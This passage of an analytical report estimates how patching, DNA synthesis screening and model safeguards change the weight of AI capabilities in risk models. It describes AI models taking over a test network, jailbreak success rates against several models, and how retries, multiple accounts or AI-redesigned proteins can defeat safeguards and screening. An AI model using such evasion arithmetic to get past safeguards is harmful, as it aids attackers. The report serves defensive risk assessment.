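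The rise in exploitation up to that point therefore belongs mostly in the baseline risk. Slower patching can still change the weight on an AI capability, because better exploits do more damage when more computers are unpatched. But an analyst who attributed the whole rise to AI would count the same change twice, once as slower patching and once as uplift.

### The surge in flaws that AI finds

The number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. Because the total has more than doubled, that share now amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from 700 or fewer. The share may also rise later, since attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public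 in October or November.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation in early November. Both findings could be right if attackers were using more flaws without carrying out many more attacks. In that case, the number of exploited flaws would be a poor guide to harm.

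Patching has kept pace in some places but not in others. Large software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. But Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck had reviewed the public ledger of flaws found by Anthropic's AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, which means about 4 percent were fixed. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog so large that some programs for reporting flaws have closed, including the one for cURL, a widely used piece of software.

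How all this affects the weights depends on whether each flaw has been fixed and whether users have installed the patch. When Anthropic reports a flaw privately and nobody fixes it, an attacker still has to find it, so the weight on finding unknown flaws should not fall. When the software's maker publishes a patch, the attacker no longer has to find the flaw, and the weight on exploiting known flaws rises until users have installed the patch. After that, neither capability is useful against that flaw.

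Exploiting known flaws quickly most clearly deserves a higher weight, because there are so many new patches and so many computers are still unpatched after four weeks. The weight on finding unknown flaws should fall for software whose makers fix a large part of what AI can find. For software that updates itself within hours, finding unknown flaws should gain weight relative to exploiting known ones, because known flaws lose their value almost at once and an attacker needs a new one. The weight on moving through networks undetected should rise wherever entry becomes easier, because more attackers then get far enough to need that capability.

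Recent attacks support putting more weight on known weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses. Their AI tools searched faster and more thoroughly than people do and cost little to run.

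### How long intruders go unnoticed

To estimate the effect of detection, an analyst needs the probability that defenders notice and stop an intruder before the intruder completes the next step. The usual statistic is dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before being discovered. The median dwell time reported by Mandiant rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, and it was 122 days for espionage. Over the same period, the share of organizations that detected the intrusion themselves, instead of hearing about it from someone else, rose from 43 to 52 percent.

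Dwell time can rise or fall for reasons other than the quality of detection. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to more cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs under false identities, both of which involve patient intruders. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the criminals' ransom demand, so if criminals work faster, dwell time falls even if detection has not improved.

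Organizations that discovered intrusions themselves took about nine days to do so, according to Help Net Security's account of the Mandiant report. If detection were equally likely at every moment, with a median of nine days, an attacker who needed nine days would escape notice half the time. Shortening the attack to 15 hours, with no other change, would raise that to about 95 percent.

But AI-driven attacks are currently noisy, and the NCSC says this makes them easy to detect. If the noise let defenders detect intrusions ten times as fast, the 15-hour attacker would escape notice only 62 percent of the time. No published figure establishes how much the noise speeds up detection, so an analyst should try several values. Even the nine-day figure makes defenders look faster than they are, because it leaves out intrusions that they never noticed or that outsiders reported to them.

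Detection also varies between devices. Mandiant notes that standard monitoring software cannot run on many of the devices that connect a company to the internet, such as routers. Intruders using one piece of malware built for these devices stayed for an average of 393 days. A single detection probability for the whole network would hide these gaps, and an AI model that is good at finding such gaps should get a higher weight than one that moves quickly between well-monitored computers.

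### An attack with nobody defending

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a test of the part of an attack that patching statistics leave out. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way to break in. Both Astra models took control of the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Only that April, AISI had reported the first success by any AI model on its small, weakly defended test network.

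In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the AI models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's systems. They devised experiments, combined what they learned from different machines and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. At these prices, attackers could afford many more attempts, so the yearly number of attempts in the risk model would rise as well as the probability of success.

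*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. We can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate on the test network is above about 78 percent. We can't tell from these runs how the rate would vary between networks, because all 12 used the same one.

The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team was watching and no human or AI responded to alarms, so the test left out much of the detection step. AISI also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons and used patches from before September 2026. A mistake in the router's settings let the AI models reach internal systems without first breaking into the internet-facing computers, so the test largely skipped the entry step too.

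These conditions made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder. The network had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems common in real companies. It also had no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on, and an attack through those might be easier or harder. Many real computers remain unpatched for months, so the old patches are less of a drawback than they seem.

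*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards against cyber misuse in place, because the tests took place with them disabled. The access factor should account for that difference, and lowering the success rate as well would count the safeguards twice.

AISI has shown that AI can take over a well-built network once it has a foothold and nobody responds. To cause harm this way, an attacker must also get unrestricted use of such a model, gain entry to a network and finish before defenders intervene. The result is good evidence that the takeover step has a high probability of success, which makes the estimates for entry and detection more important. A weak point that mattered little when few intruders could exploit it may now decide whether an attack succeeds.

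### From the data to a dated probability

The following example shows how an analyst can turn data like these into a step probability. A criminal group tries to enter a company in December 2026 through a flaw listed in CISA's catalog. The exposure figures come partly from Qualys, and the rest of the numbers are invented.

1. Define the step, the targets and the date. "Exploits a flaw" is too vague, because the answer differs between a zero-day and a flaw with a year-old patch.

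2. Estimate the exposed share for each period in the flaw's life. Before the patch it is 100 percent. Qualys found 88 percent of instances open at the time of listing and 35 percent four weeks later. If we treat the listing as the release of the patch, a straight line between those points gives an average of about 60 percent. For the period after that, 20 percent is a reasonable guess between 35 percent and the long tail of 9.

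3. Estimate when the attempts occur, with and without AI. AI may help attackers find more zero-days and write exploits sooner after a patch, so that more of their attempts come while most targets are still exposed.

| Period | Targets exposed | Attempts without AI | Attempts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 100% | 20% | 30% |
| First four weeks | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Later | 20% | 30% | 10% |
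| Average exposure | | 56% | 68% |

4. Multiply the average exposure by the chance that the exploit works on an exposed target. With chances of 0.5 without AI and 0.7 with it, the step succeeds 28 percent of the time without AI and 48 percent with it.

5. Allow for several flaws at once. If a company has two such flaws, and the attacker tries both independently, the chance of entry without AI is 48 percent. With three flaws it is 63 percent.

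6. Widen the range for the age of the data. The Qualys figures describe 2025, before the number of recorded flaws doubled. If the exposed share in the first four weeks could be anywhere from 50 to 75 percent, the result for a single flaw is 26 to 32 percent without AI and 43 to 54 percent with it.

7. Publish the estimate with its date, the period and sample behind each input, and the assumptions that came from judgment. For individual flaws, the analyst can then use daily exploit prediction scores to see when the estimate needs another look.

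Detection has its own step probability, which an analyst can calculate by comparing the time the attacker needs with the time defenders take to respond.

The example also shows which data deserve the most effort. If we put in the 2024 patching rates for the first four weeks, the result without AI falls only from 28 to 27 percent, because many of the attempts come before or soon after the patch. Going from two flaws to three changes the result far more. The timing of attempts, which the analyst had to guess, has a Shapley share of more than a third of what AI adds.

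## Estimating the effect of DNA synthesis screening

Unlike software patching, which takes effect one computer at a time, the main defense against engineered pathogens depends on several hundred companies that make DNA to order. A researcher sends one of these companies a genetic sequence as text and receives the DNA by mail. Because a virus is little more than a short genetic sequence in a protein shell, someone with the right DNA and enough laboratory skill can build some viruses without a sample.

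Screening means that the provider checks an order before shipping it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks. In sequence screening, the provider compares the order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If something matches, the provider moves to legitimacy screening and checks whether the customer has a good reason to want the sequence, as many vaccine researchers do. Sequence screening is cheap, but legitimacy screening has been slow and expensive, which is one reason many providers skip it.

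IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports an assessment of more than 200 other points at which someone could obstruct a biological attack, none of which looked as promising as DNA synthesis screening. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have a stake in that conclusion. But the reasoning is sound, because most routes to an engineered pathogen need synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals far more about the buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes.

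### Three numbers

To put screening into a risk model, an analyst needs the share of providers that screen (s), the probability that a provider that screens stops a dangerous order (q), and the probability that an attacker whose order fails can get the material some other way (a). For an attacker who places one order with a provider picked at random:

P(gets the material) = 1 − s × q × (1 − a)

If 80 percent of providers screen orders, those providers stop 90 percent of the dangerous orders they receive, and half of the attackers they stop find another source, then attackers still get the material 64 percent of the time, a reduction of 36 percent.

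Published figures for the first number range from about 10 to about 80 percent. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that an outsider can identify. In 2018, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* put the unscreened part of the market at about 20 percent. Both could be roughly right, since a few large companies that screen may sell most of the DNA. But an attacker can choose a small seller, so the share of providers fits the formula better than the share of the market. The 10 percent figure is probably too low, because some providers screen without advertising it, and too broad, because only around 200 companies make gene-length DNA.

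Attackers can also try more than once. If they order from three randomly chosen providers that decide independently, the probability that all three orders fail is (s × q)³. With a detection rate of 90 percent, that probability is 0.07 percent when 10 percent of providers screen, 0.6 percent when 20 percent do, and 37 percent when 80 percent do. IFP describes a more detailed risk model that also includes attackers who give up beforehand or whom a provider reports to the police. In that model too, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60 percent of providers screen.

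All of this assumes that attackers can't tell which providers screen. If they can identify one that doesn't, the other providers' screening won't stop them. IFP therefore opposes public lists of companies that screen, although such lists would reward responsible firms.

The third number is the hardest to estimate. Laboratories can make DNA on site with benchtop synthesizers. Up to five times as many manufacturers make short fragments as make gene-length DNA, and a short fragment gives a screener less information. Some people can also obtain a live pathogen, which IFP considers about as important to control as synthetic DNA. Staff at Sentinel Bio write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that better methods of joining short fragments have made gene-length screening insufficient by itself. They have championed screening, but they acknowledge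 that it may one day prove less robust than they had hoped.

### What a 97 percent detection rate measures

The best-known detection figure comes from a study of proteins redesigned by AI. Most sequence screening looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but AI protein design software can make a protein's sequence quite different while preserving its shape and perhaps its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source software to design such variants of proteins of concern and ran them through the screening tools that DNA providers use, working entirely on computers. Four commercial DNA synthesis companies took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's summary of the work.

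At first, some of the tools could not detect the variants reliably and missed thousands of them. The developers then patched their tools. A companion paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the tools ultimately detected an average of 97 percent of the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

That 97 percent is the share detected among variants selected by a computer. Nobody knows how many of the variants would work in a living cell. IFP mentions laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. If that holds for dangerous proteins, many of the variants that got through screening would have been useless to an attacker. But the calculation needs the detection rate among variants that do work, which could be higher or lower than 97 percent.

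An average over tools can also hide a weak one. If four tools caught 99, 99, 99 and 91 percent of variants, the average would be 97 percent, but the fourth tool would miss nine times as many variants as each of the others. Zakaria and colleagues note that performance still varied among tools when researchers later tested updated versions on fragments of redesigned sequences.

The largest gap is between how often screening tools flag a sequence and how often companies refuse the order. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a made-up organization with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members pledge to screen. If we treat the 13 as a random sample of members, the members' true rate of refusing such orders is at most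 about 36 percent, with 95 percent confidence. IFP says that a 2025 study of this kind drew heated debate about its methods, but that unpublished studies support the general finding.

For an ordinary dangerous order, then, an analyst who enters 0.97 for q is almost certainly far too optimistic. The 97 percent figure is only the probability that an up-to-date tool flags an AI-redesigned protein, given that the provider runs the tool and acts on the result.

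### Why better screening raises the weight on evading it

Skill at evading screening matters little when attackers can avoid screening altogether. IFP argues that AI-assisted evasion is not yet the most urgent problem because, where few providers screen, an attacker can order from one that doesn't. As more providers screen, attackers lose that option and the skill starts to matter.

Suppose an attacker can obtain DNA only by placing a single order, and then has to build a virus from it, a step that succeeds 10 percent of the time. Providers that screen stop 90 percent of dangerous orders. One AI model doubles the success rate of the laboratory work to 20 percent. Another gives no help in the laboratory but halves the share of dangerous orders that screening stops, to 45 percent.

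When 10 percent of providers screen, an order gets through 91 percent of the time and the attack succeeds 9.1 percent of the time. The laboratory model adds 9.1 percentage points to the attack's chance of success, and the evasion model adds 0.45. If these were the only two capabilities, evasion would have a relative weight of about 5 percent.

When 80 percent of providers screen, an order gets through 28 percent of the time and the attack succeeds 2.8 percent of the time. The laboratory model now adds only 2.8 percentage points to the chance of success, because most attackers never get the DNA it would help them use. The evasion model adds 3.6 points. The evasion model's relative weight has risen to 56 percent, even though total risk has fallen by more than two thirds.

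As in the two-route example, the defense leaves the marginal weight of its own step unchanged. But the evasion skill adds 36 percentage points to the chance of obtaining DNA when most providers screen, compared with 4.5 when few do.

The reversal also depends on the other two numbers. If half of the attackers who fail to order DNA could find another source, the weight on evasion would rise only to 22 percent. If providers improved their tools so much that AI could no longer lower the detection rate, evasion would deserve no weight. Evaluators therefore need to test AI models against current screening tools, since a score against last year's tools is weak evidence of how far AI can lower today's detection rate. The reversal is sharper when attackers can order repeatedly. For an attacker who can place three orders, halving the detection rate raises the chance of getting the DNA by less than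 a tenth of a percentage point when 10 percent of providers screen, and by 33 points when 80 percent do.

The reversal is an inference from the arithmetic of a chain of steps and from evidence that screening is still patchy. No one has measured it directly. The inference is enough to determine which direction the weights should move, but the size of the change depends on estimates that are still rough.

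### New rules in the United States

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another organization, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

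The policy takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and use mock attacks to test screening tools and suppliers. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

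In the formula, certification should raise the share of providers that screen, NIST's testing should raise the detection rate, and the rule for benchtop machines should reduce the availability of other sources. However, the policy binds buyers who take federal money, and an attacker probably doesn't. It hinders that attacker only if suppliers decide to screen everybody. NTI points out that suppliers aren't required to screen orders from private customers, and that suppliers without federally funded customers have little reason to pay for it. Still, IFP knows of at least one German provider that adopted a better screening tool under the earlier US rules because its customers wanted to qualify for federal grants.

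*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes three biosecurity specialists who see further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries about sequences below the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only in the United States and only to newly sold synthesizers, so the many machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse. She adds that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

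### Pending laws in the US, EU and UK

Congress could close the largest gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, S. 3741, that would require every provider selling to US customers to screen, and would also require audits and adversarial tests. A second bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to develop technical standards, which could improve detection but would not by themselves oblige anyone to screen. NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, early in the next Congress and to give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of DNA manufacturers, among the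 signers of a letter calling for legislation.

The European Union is considering a similar mandate. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the proposed Biotech Act would cover every business that makes or sells nucleic acids in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of global annual revenue. They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. The United Kingdom published detailed guidance in 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

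Even if the American and European laws pass, they may not be enough. By IFP's count, the US has 25 percent of gene-length providers and the EU has 11 percent. Their combined 36 percent is well short of the 50 to 60 percent at which the benefit starts to climb quickly. China has 33 percent and no national screening policy, although some of its largest providers screen voluntarily. The US laws could also affect foreign suppliers, because US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA and suppliers would have to screen to keep them. Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. But an attacker can still go to a supplier that has no American customers.

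### Which date belongs in the weight

US policy shows the danger of counting a rule too early. The government announced an earlier framework in April 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, providers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more from April 26, 2025, and of 50 or more from October 13, 2026. Nine days after the first date, an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime, the official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, stated only that a new version would follow. An analyst who entered the 50-nucleotide rule in 2024 with its planned date would have been at least a year early.

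The table applies the formula to three stages of such a rule, using invented inputs. As before, one AI capability raises the laboratory success rate from 10 to 20 percent, and the other halves the detection rate.

| | Announced | In force, little testing | In force, tested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers that screen | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Dangerous orders they stop | 50% | 50% | 90% |
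| Stopped attackers who find another source | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Attacker gets the material | 88% | 80% | 57% |
| Relative weight on evasion | 6% | 11% | 28% |
| Relative weight on laboratory skill | 94% | 89% | 72% |

An analyst who treats the announcement as if enforcement had begun would give evasion more than four times its correct weight. A model that is good at laboratory work but poor at evasion would then look safer than it is. The middle column matters because the legal deadline can pass before anyone has tested the screening. NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on available funding, so proper testing could begin well after October 2027.

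Weights dated December 2026 should therefore use the screening that providers do now, including any they have adopted early in anticipation of the rules. Bills that Congress has not passed should affect only forecasts for 2028 or later, where the analyst can calculate weights with and without the law and average the two sets according to the probability that it passes.

### What forecasters expect from safeguards

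In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate the combined effect of screening and model safeguards by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how that likelihood would change under various conditions. The median expert's baseline was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

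In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA providers to screen orders and customers. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, includes the 1.5 and 0.4 percent figures but not the 1.25, so a reader could easily overestimate the drop.

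The 0.4 percent forecast doesn't show the effect of screening alone, because it assumes both measures are in place. It also assumes mandatory screening in major economies, which goes much further than NSTM-6. A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of its conditions. If major economies had all passed screening laws, people would probably be taking biological risk more seriously in other ways too, and forecasters may have allowed for that.

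Comparing medians can also misstate how much change experts expect. Suppose three experts put the baseline risk at 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent, and the risk with AI at 1.5, 0.3 and 2 percent respectively. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. But one expert expects a fifteenfold increase, one expects none and one expects a doubling, so the median of their individual increases is twofold. To find how much difference people expect a safeguard to make, an analyst needs each person's estimates with and without it. Expected harm also depends on the mean, which a few high estimates can pull far above the median.

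The survey provides a check on a finished risk model. Specialists think strong safeguards could undo most of the added risk, so a model in which the same safeguards hardly mattered would need a good explanation. The survey's estimates of the risk level are less firm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after a later laboratory trial.

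### Testing the reversal on a model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk into parts that show where screening would enter. His model concerns individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and it has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
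- the share who would still be caught or stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the probability that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent without further AI help, and would be about 1.0 percent if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90 percent ranges are very wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the help and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. These figures are broadly in line with the survey's, but the Forecasting Research Institute helped run Righetti's review, and the survey asked about a wider range of events.

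Screening belongs in the third parameter. Righetti sets that parameter at 67 percent for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology and 33 percent for everyone else, with or without AI. Yet he also says the AI coach can help attackers get around defenses such as DNA screening. Using the same value with and without AI is reasonable while screening is patchy, since there is little for the AI to get around, but it becomes a mistake once screening works.

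Suppose better screening raises the share caught or stopped from 33 to 60 percent. This is roughly the result if the present 33 percent comes entirely from other causes, 80 percent of providers screen with 90 percent detection, and attackers can order three times. For simplicity, the calculation applies these shares to everyone and scales Righetti's totals to match. The last row is an upper limit, which assumes that AI that already coaches attackers also lets them avoid every way of being caught.

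| | 33% caught or stopped | 60% caught or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability without AI help | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| Annual probability with AI coaching | 1.0% | 0.60% |
| Added by coaching | 0.85 points | 0.51 points |
| Added on top by perfect evasion | 0.49 points | 0.90 points |

Here too the order reverses, with coaching adding more than evasion at first and less once screening has improved. Doubling all of Righetti's uncertain totals would double every entry and leave the order the same, so the result doesn't depend much on them. It does depend on how much of the third parameter AI can affect. Evading a DNA provider is a different skill from evading the police, and an evaluator who tests only the first should not credit a model with both.

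The table still assumes that screening stops the same share of attackers with and without AI. If better screening stopped 60 percent of attackers without AI, but AI kept the share at 33 percent for those who used it, the annual probability would be 0.09 percent without AI and 1.0 percent with it. AI would then add 0.91 percentage points, slightly more than before screening improved. An analyst who entered 60 percent in both cases would report an increase of 0.51 percentage points.

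## Estimating the effect of safeguards on AI models

A model safeguard limits only what attackers can get from AI, so it can reduce uplift but not baseline risk, whereas patches and DNA screening hinder attackers whether or not they use AI. Safeguards can also change much faster than patching rates or screening laws. A developer can switch a filter on or off in a day, and a newly discovered bypass can defeat it just as quickly.

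### The main safeguards

Developers can add safeguards at several points. Before training, they can remove material on topics such as cyberattacks from the data so that the model learns less about them. During training, they can teach the model to refuse harmful requests. When people use the model through the developer's servers, filters can check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Developers can also monitor activity across many conversations to find and ban suspicious accounts.

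Developers can also restrict a model to customers whose identity and purpose they have verified. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Anthropic, limited the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model. Trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar.

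Most of these measures require control over the model, but anyone can download the internal parameters of an open-weight model (its "weights", which are unrelated to risk weights) and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers cannot enforce filters, monitoring or bans on such a model, and that users can often easily undo its refusal training.

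| Safeguard | When it acts | What it changes in the calculation | Effect on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing training material | Before the model learns | Capability score | Lasts unless someone retrains the model |
| Refusals | When the model answers | Access factor | Weak |
| Filters | Before and after each answer | Access factor | None |
| Monitoring and bans | Across many requests | Access factor | None |
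| Verified access | Before the first request | Access factor | None |

### The access factor

Let r be the access factor, an attacker's chance of getting unrestricted use of a capability. If attackers who fail to get it carry on without AI, then:

expected harm = H₀ + r × (H₁ − H₀)

where H₀ is the baseline risk and H₁ is the expected harm when every attacker has unrestricted use. In the two-route example, before the defense, attackers caused $28 million of harm a year with AI and $7.4 million without it. With an access factor of 0.1, AI adds about $2.1 million instead of $20.6 million, and the total is $9.4 million. An analyst who multiplied the whole $28 million by 0.1 would get $2.8 million, less than attackers cause with no AI at all.

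Murray and colleagues leave this factor out because, they argue, determined attackers get through anyway. That is convincing for skilled criminals and state agencies, but less so for amateurs, who may give up after a few refusals. SaferAI itself found the largest uplift in amateur phishing, so the omission could matter most there. But a phishing email looks much like an ordinary business email, and a filter strict enough to stop it would block many honest users. The access factor therefore depends on both the attacker and the capability.

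When combining several groups of attackers, an analyst should weight each group's access factor by the harm AI would add for that group, not by the number of people in it. Suppose 90 percent of attackers are amateurs with an access factor of 0.05, and the rest are experts with a factor of 0.6. Weighting by number of people gives a combined factor of about 0.1. But if the experts would account for 70 percent of the added harm, the correct factor is 0.44.

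A test may show how often a single attempt gets past a safeguard, but attackers can try again, so the result also needs converting into the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds. If 5 percent of attempts work and each is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92 percent chance of getting through at least once. If each failed attempt carries a 20 percent chance that monitoring leads to a ban, the chance of getting through before being banned is only 21 percent. However, an attacker who can open ten accounts has a 90 percent chance, so bans achieve little unless the developer also checks who is opening accounts.

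Even a safeguard that attackers can always get past may slow them down enough to reduce risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) accounts for this by converting the effort of evading safeguards into an estimate of risk. Suppose an unprotected assistant would save a novice 600 hours over 200 requests, but getting each request past the safeguards takes two hours. The assistant then saves only 200 hours. At three hours per request, it saves nothing, even though every request eventually succeeds and the access factor is 1.

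The safety case assumes that novices make the same requests they would make to an unprotected assistant. A sensible attacker would skip requests that take more time than they save. Suppose each of 200 requests takes two hours to get past the safeguards, and half of them save five hours each while the other half save one. Making only the valuable requests would save a net 300 hours, compared with 200 for making them all. The assumption therefore makes safeguards look somewhat more effective than they are.

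### Uniform and uneven safeguards

Suppose one safeguard covers all four capabilities in the two-route example, and a tenth of attackers get past it. Every capability matters as much as before to those attackers and not at all to the rest. Total uplift and each marginal weight therefore fall to a tenth of their previous values, while the relative weights stay the same.

Now suppose that the developer filters only the model's help with A2, the step in which attackers take control of the server. An improvement in that skill then benefits one attacker in ten, so the skill's weight falls from 0.45 to 0.045, and its share of the total weight falls from 33 to 5 percent.

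| Step | No safeguards | Factor of 0.1 on everything | Factor of 0.1 on A2, future help only | Factor of 0.1 on A2, all help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.36 (26%) | 0.036 (26%) | 0.36 (37%) | 0.198 (23%) |
| A2 | 0.45 (33%) | 0.045 (33%) | 0.045 (5%) | 0.045 (5%) |
| B1 | 0.16 (12%) | 0.016 (12%) | 0.16 (17%) | 0.178 (21%) |
| B2 | 0.40 (29%) | 0.040 (29%) | 0.40 (41%) | 0.445 (51%) |

The "future help only" column assumes that attackers keep the AI help they already have with A2, for example because older, unfiltered models remain available. In the last column, the filter takes away that help too, so the probability of completing A2 falls from 0.4 to 0.22, close to the 0.2 that attackers manage without AI. Skill at A1 becomes less valuable because attackers who reach the server take it over less often.

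Safeguards cover some capabilities more than others. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each acknowledged that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities and added safeguards against them. If these safeguards worked, cyber capabilities would have gained relative weight that year even if AI had become no better at hacking.

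### How well the safeguards hold

Results from 2026 differ greatly between developers. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. If each attempt had an independent 64 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 95 percent of the time, so the access factor for GLM-5.3 is effectively 1.

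The Claude result is harder to turn into a number. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and results from simple techniques are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do. A record of no successes is also stronger evidence after many attempts than after a few. With 95 percent confidence, no successes in 20 independent attempts would put the true success rate below 14 percent, while none in 300 would put it below 1 percent.

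Government testers reached similar conclusions about other open-weight models. The UK's AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task but complied when asked a few more times. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, report that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not prevent it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

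The two institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. The testers had disabled the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full capability, but the public versions have them on. If an attacker had less than about a 14 percent chance of getting past those safeguards, Kimi K3 would be the more useful model for this attack. That threshold is rough because it rests on ten attempts per model, but it shows how much a ranking of models can depend on the access factor.

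Developers' descriptions of their safeguards may not be enough to estimate the safeguards' effect. According to the AI Lab Watch post, some companies' filters are adequate if enabled, but it is unclear whether they are always on. xAI reported that its model answered at most 1 percent of harmful requests, even when users tried to get around its refusals. Yet the post reports that the model did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon, while acknowledging that xAI may have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose. The survey of biology forecasters can't provide an access factor either, because it combined model safeguards with DNA screening.

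### Why an access factor can change suddenly

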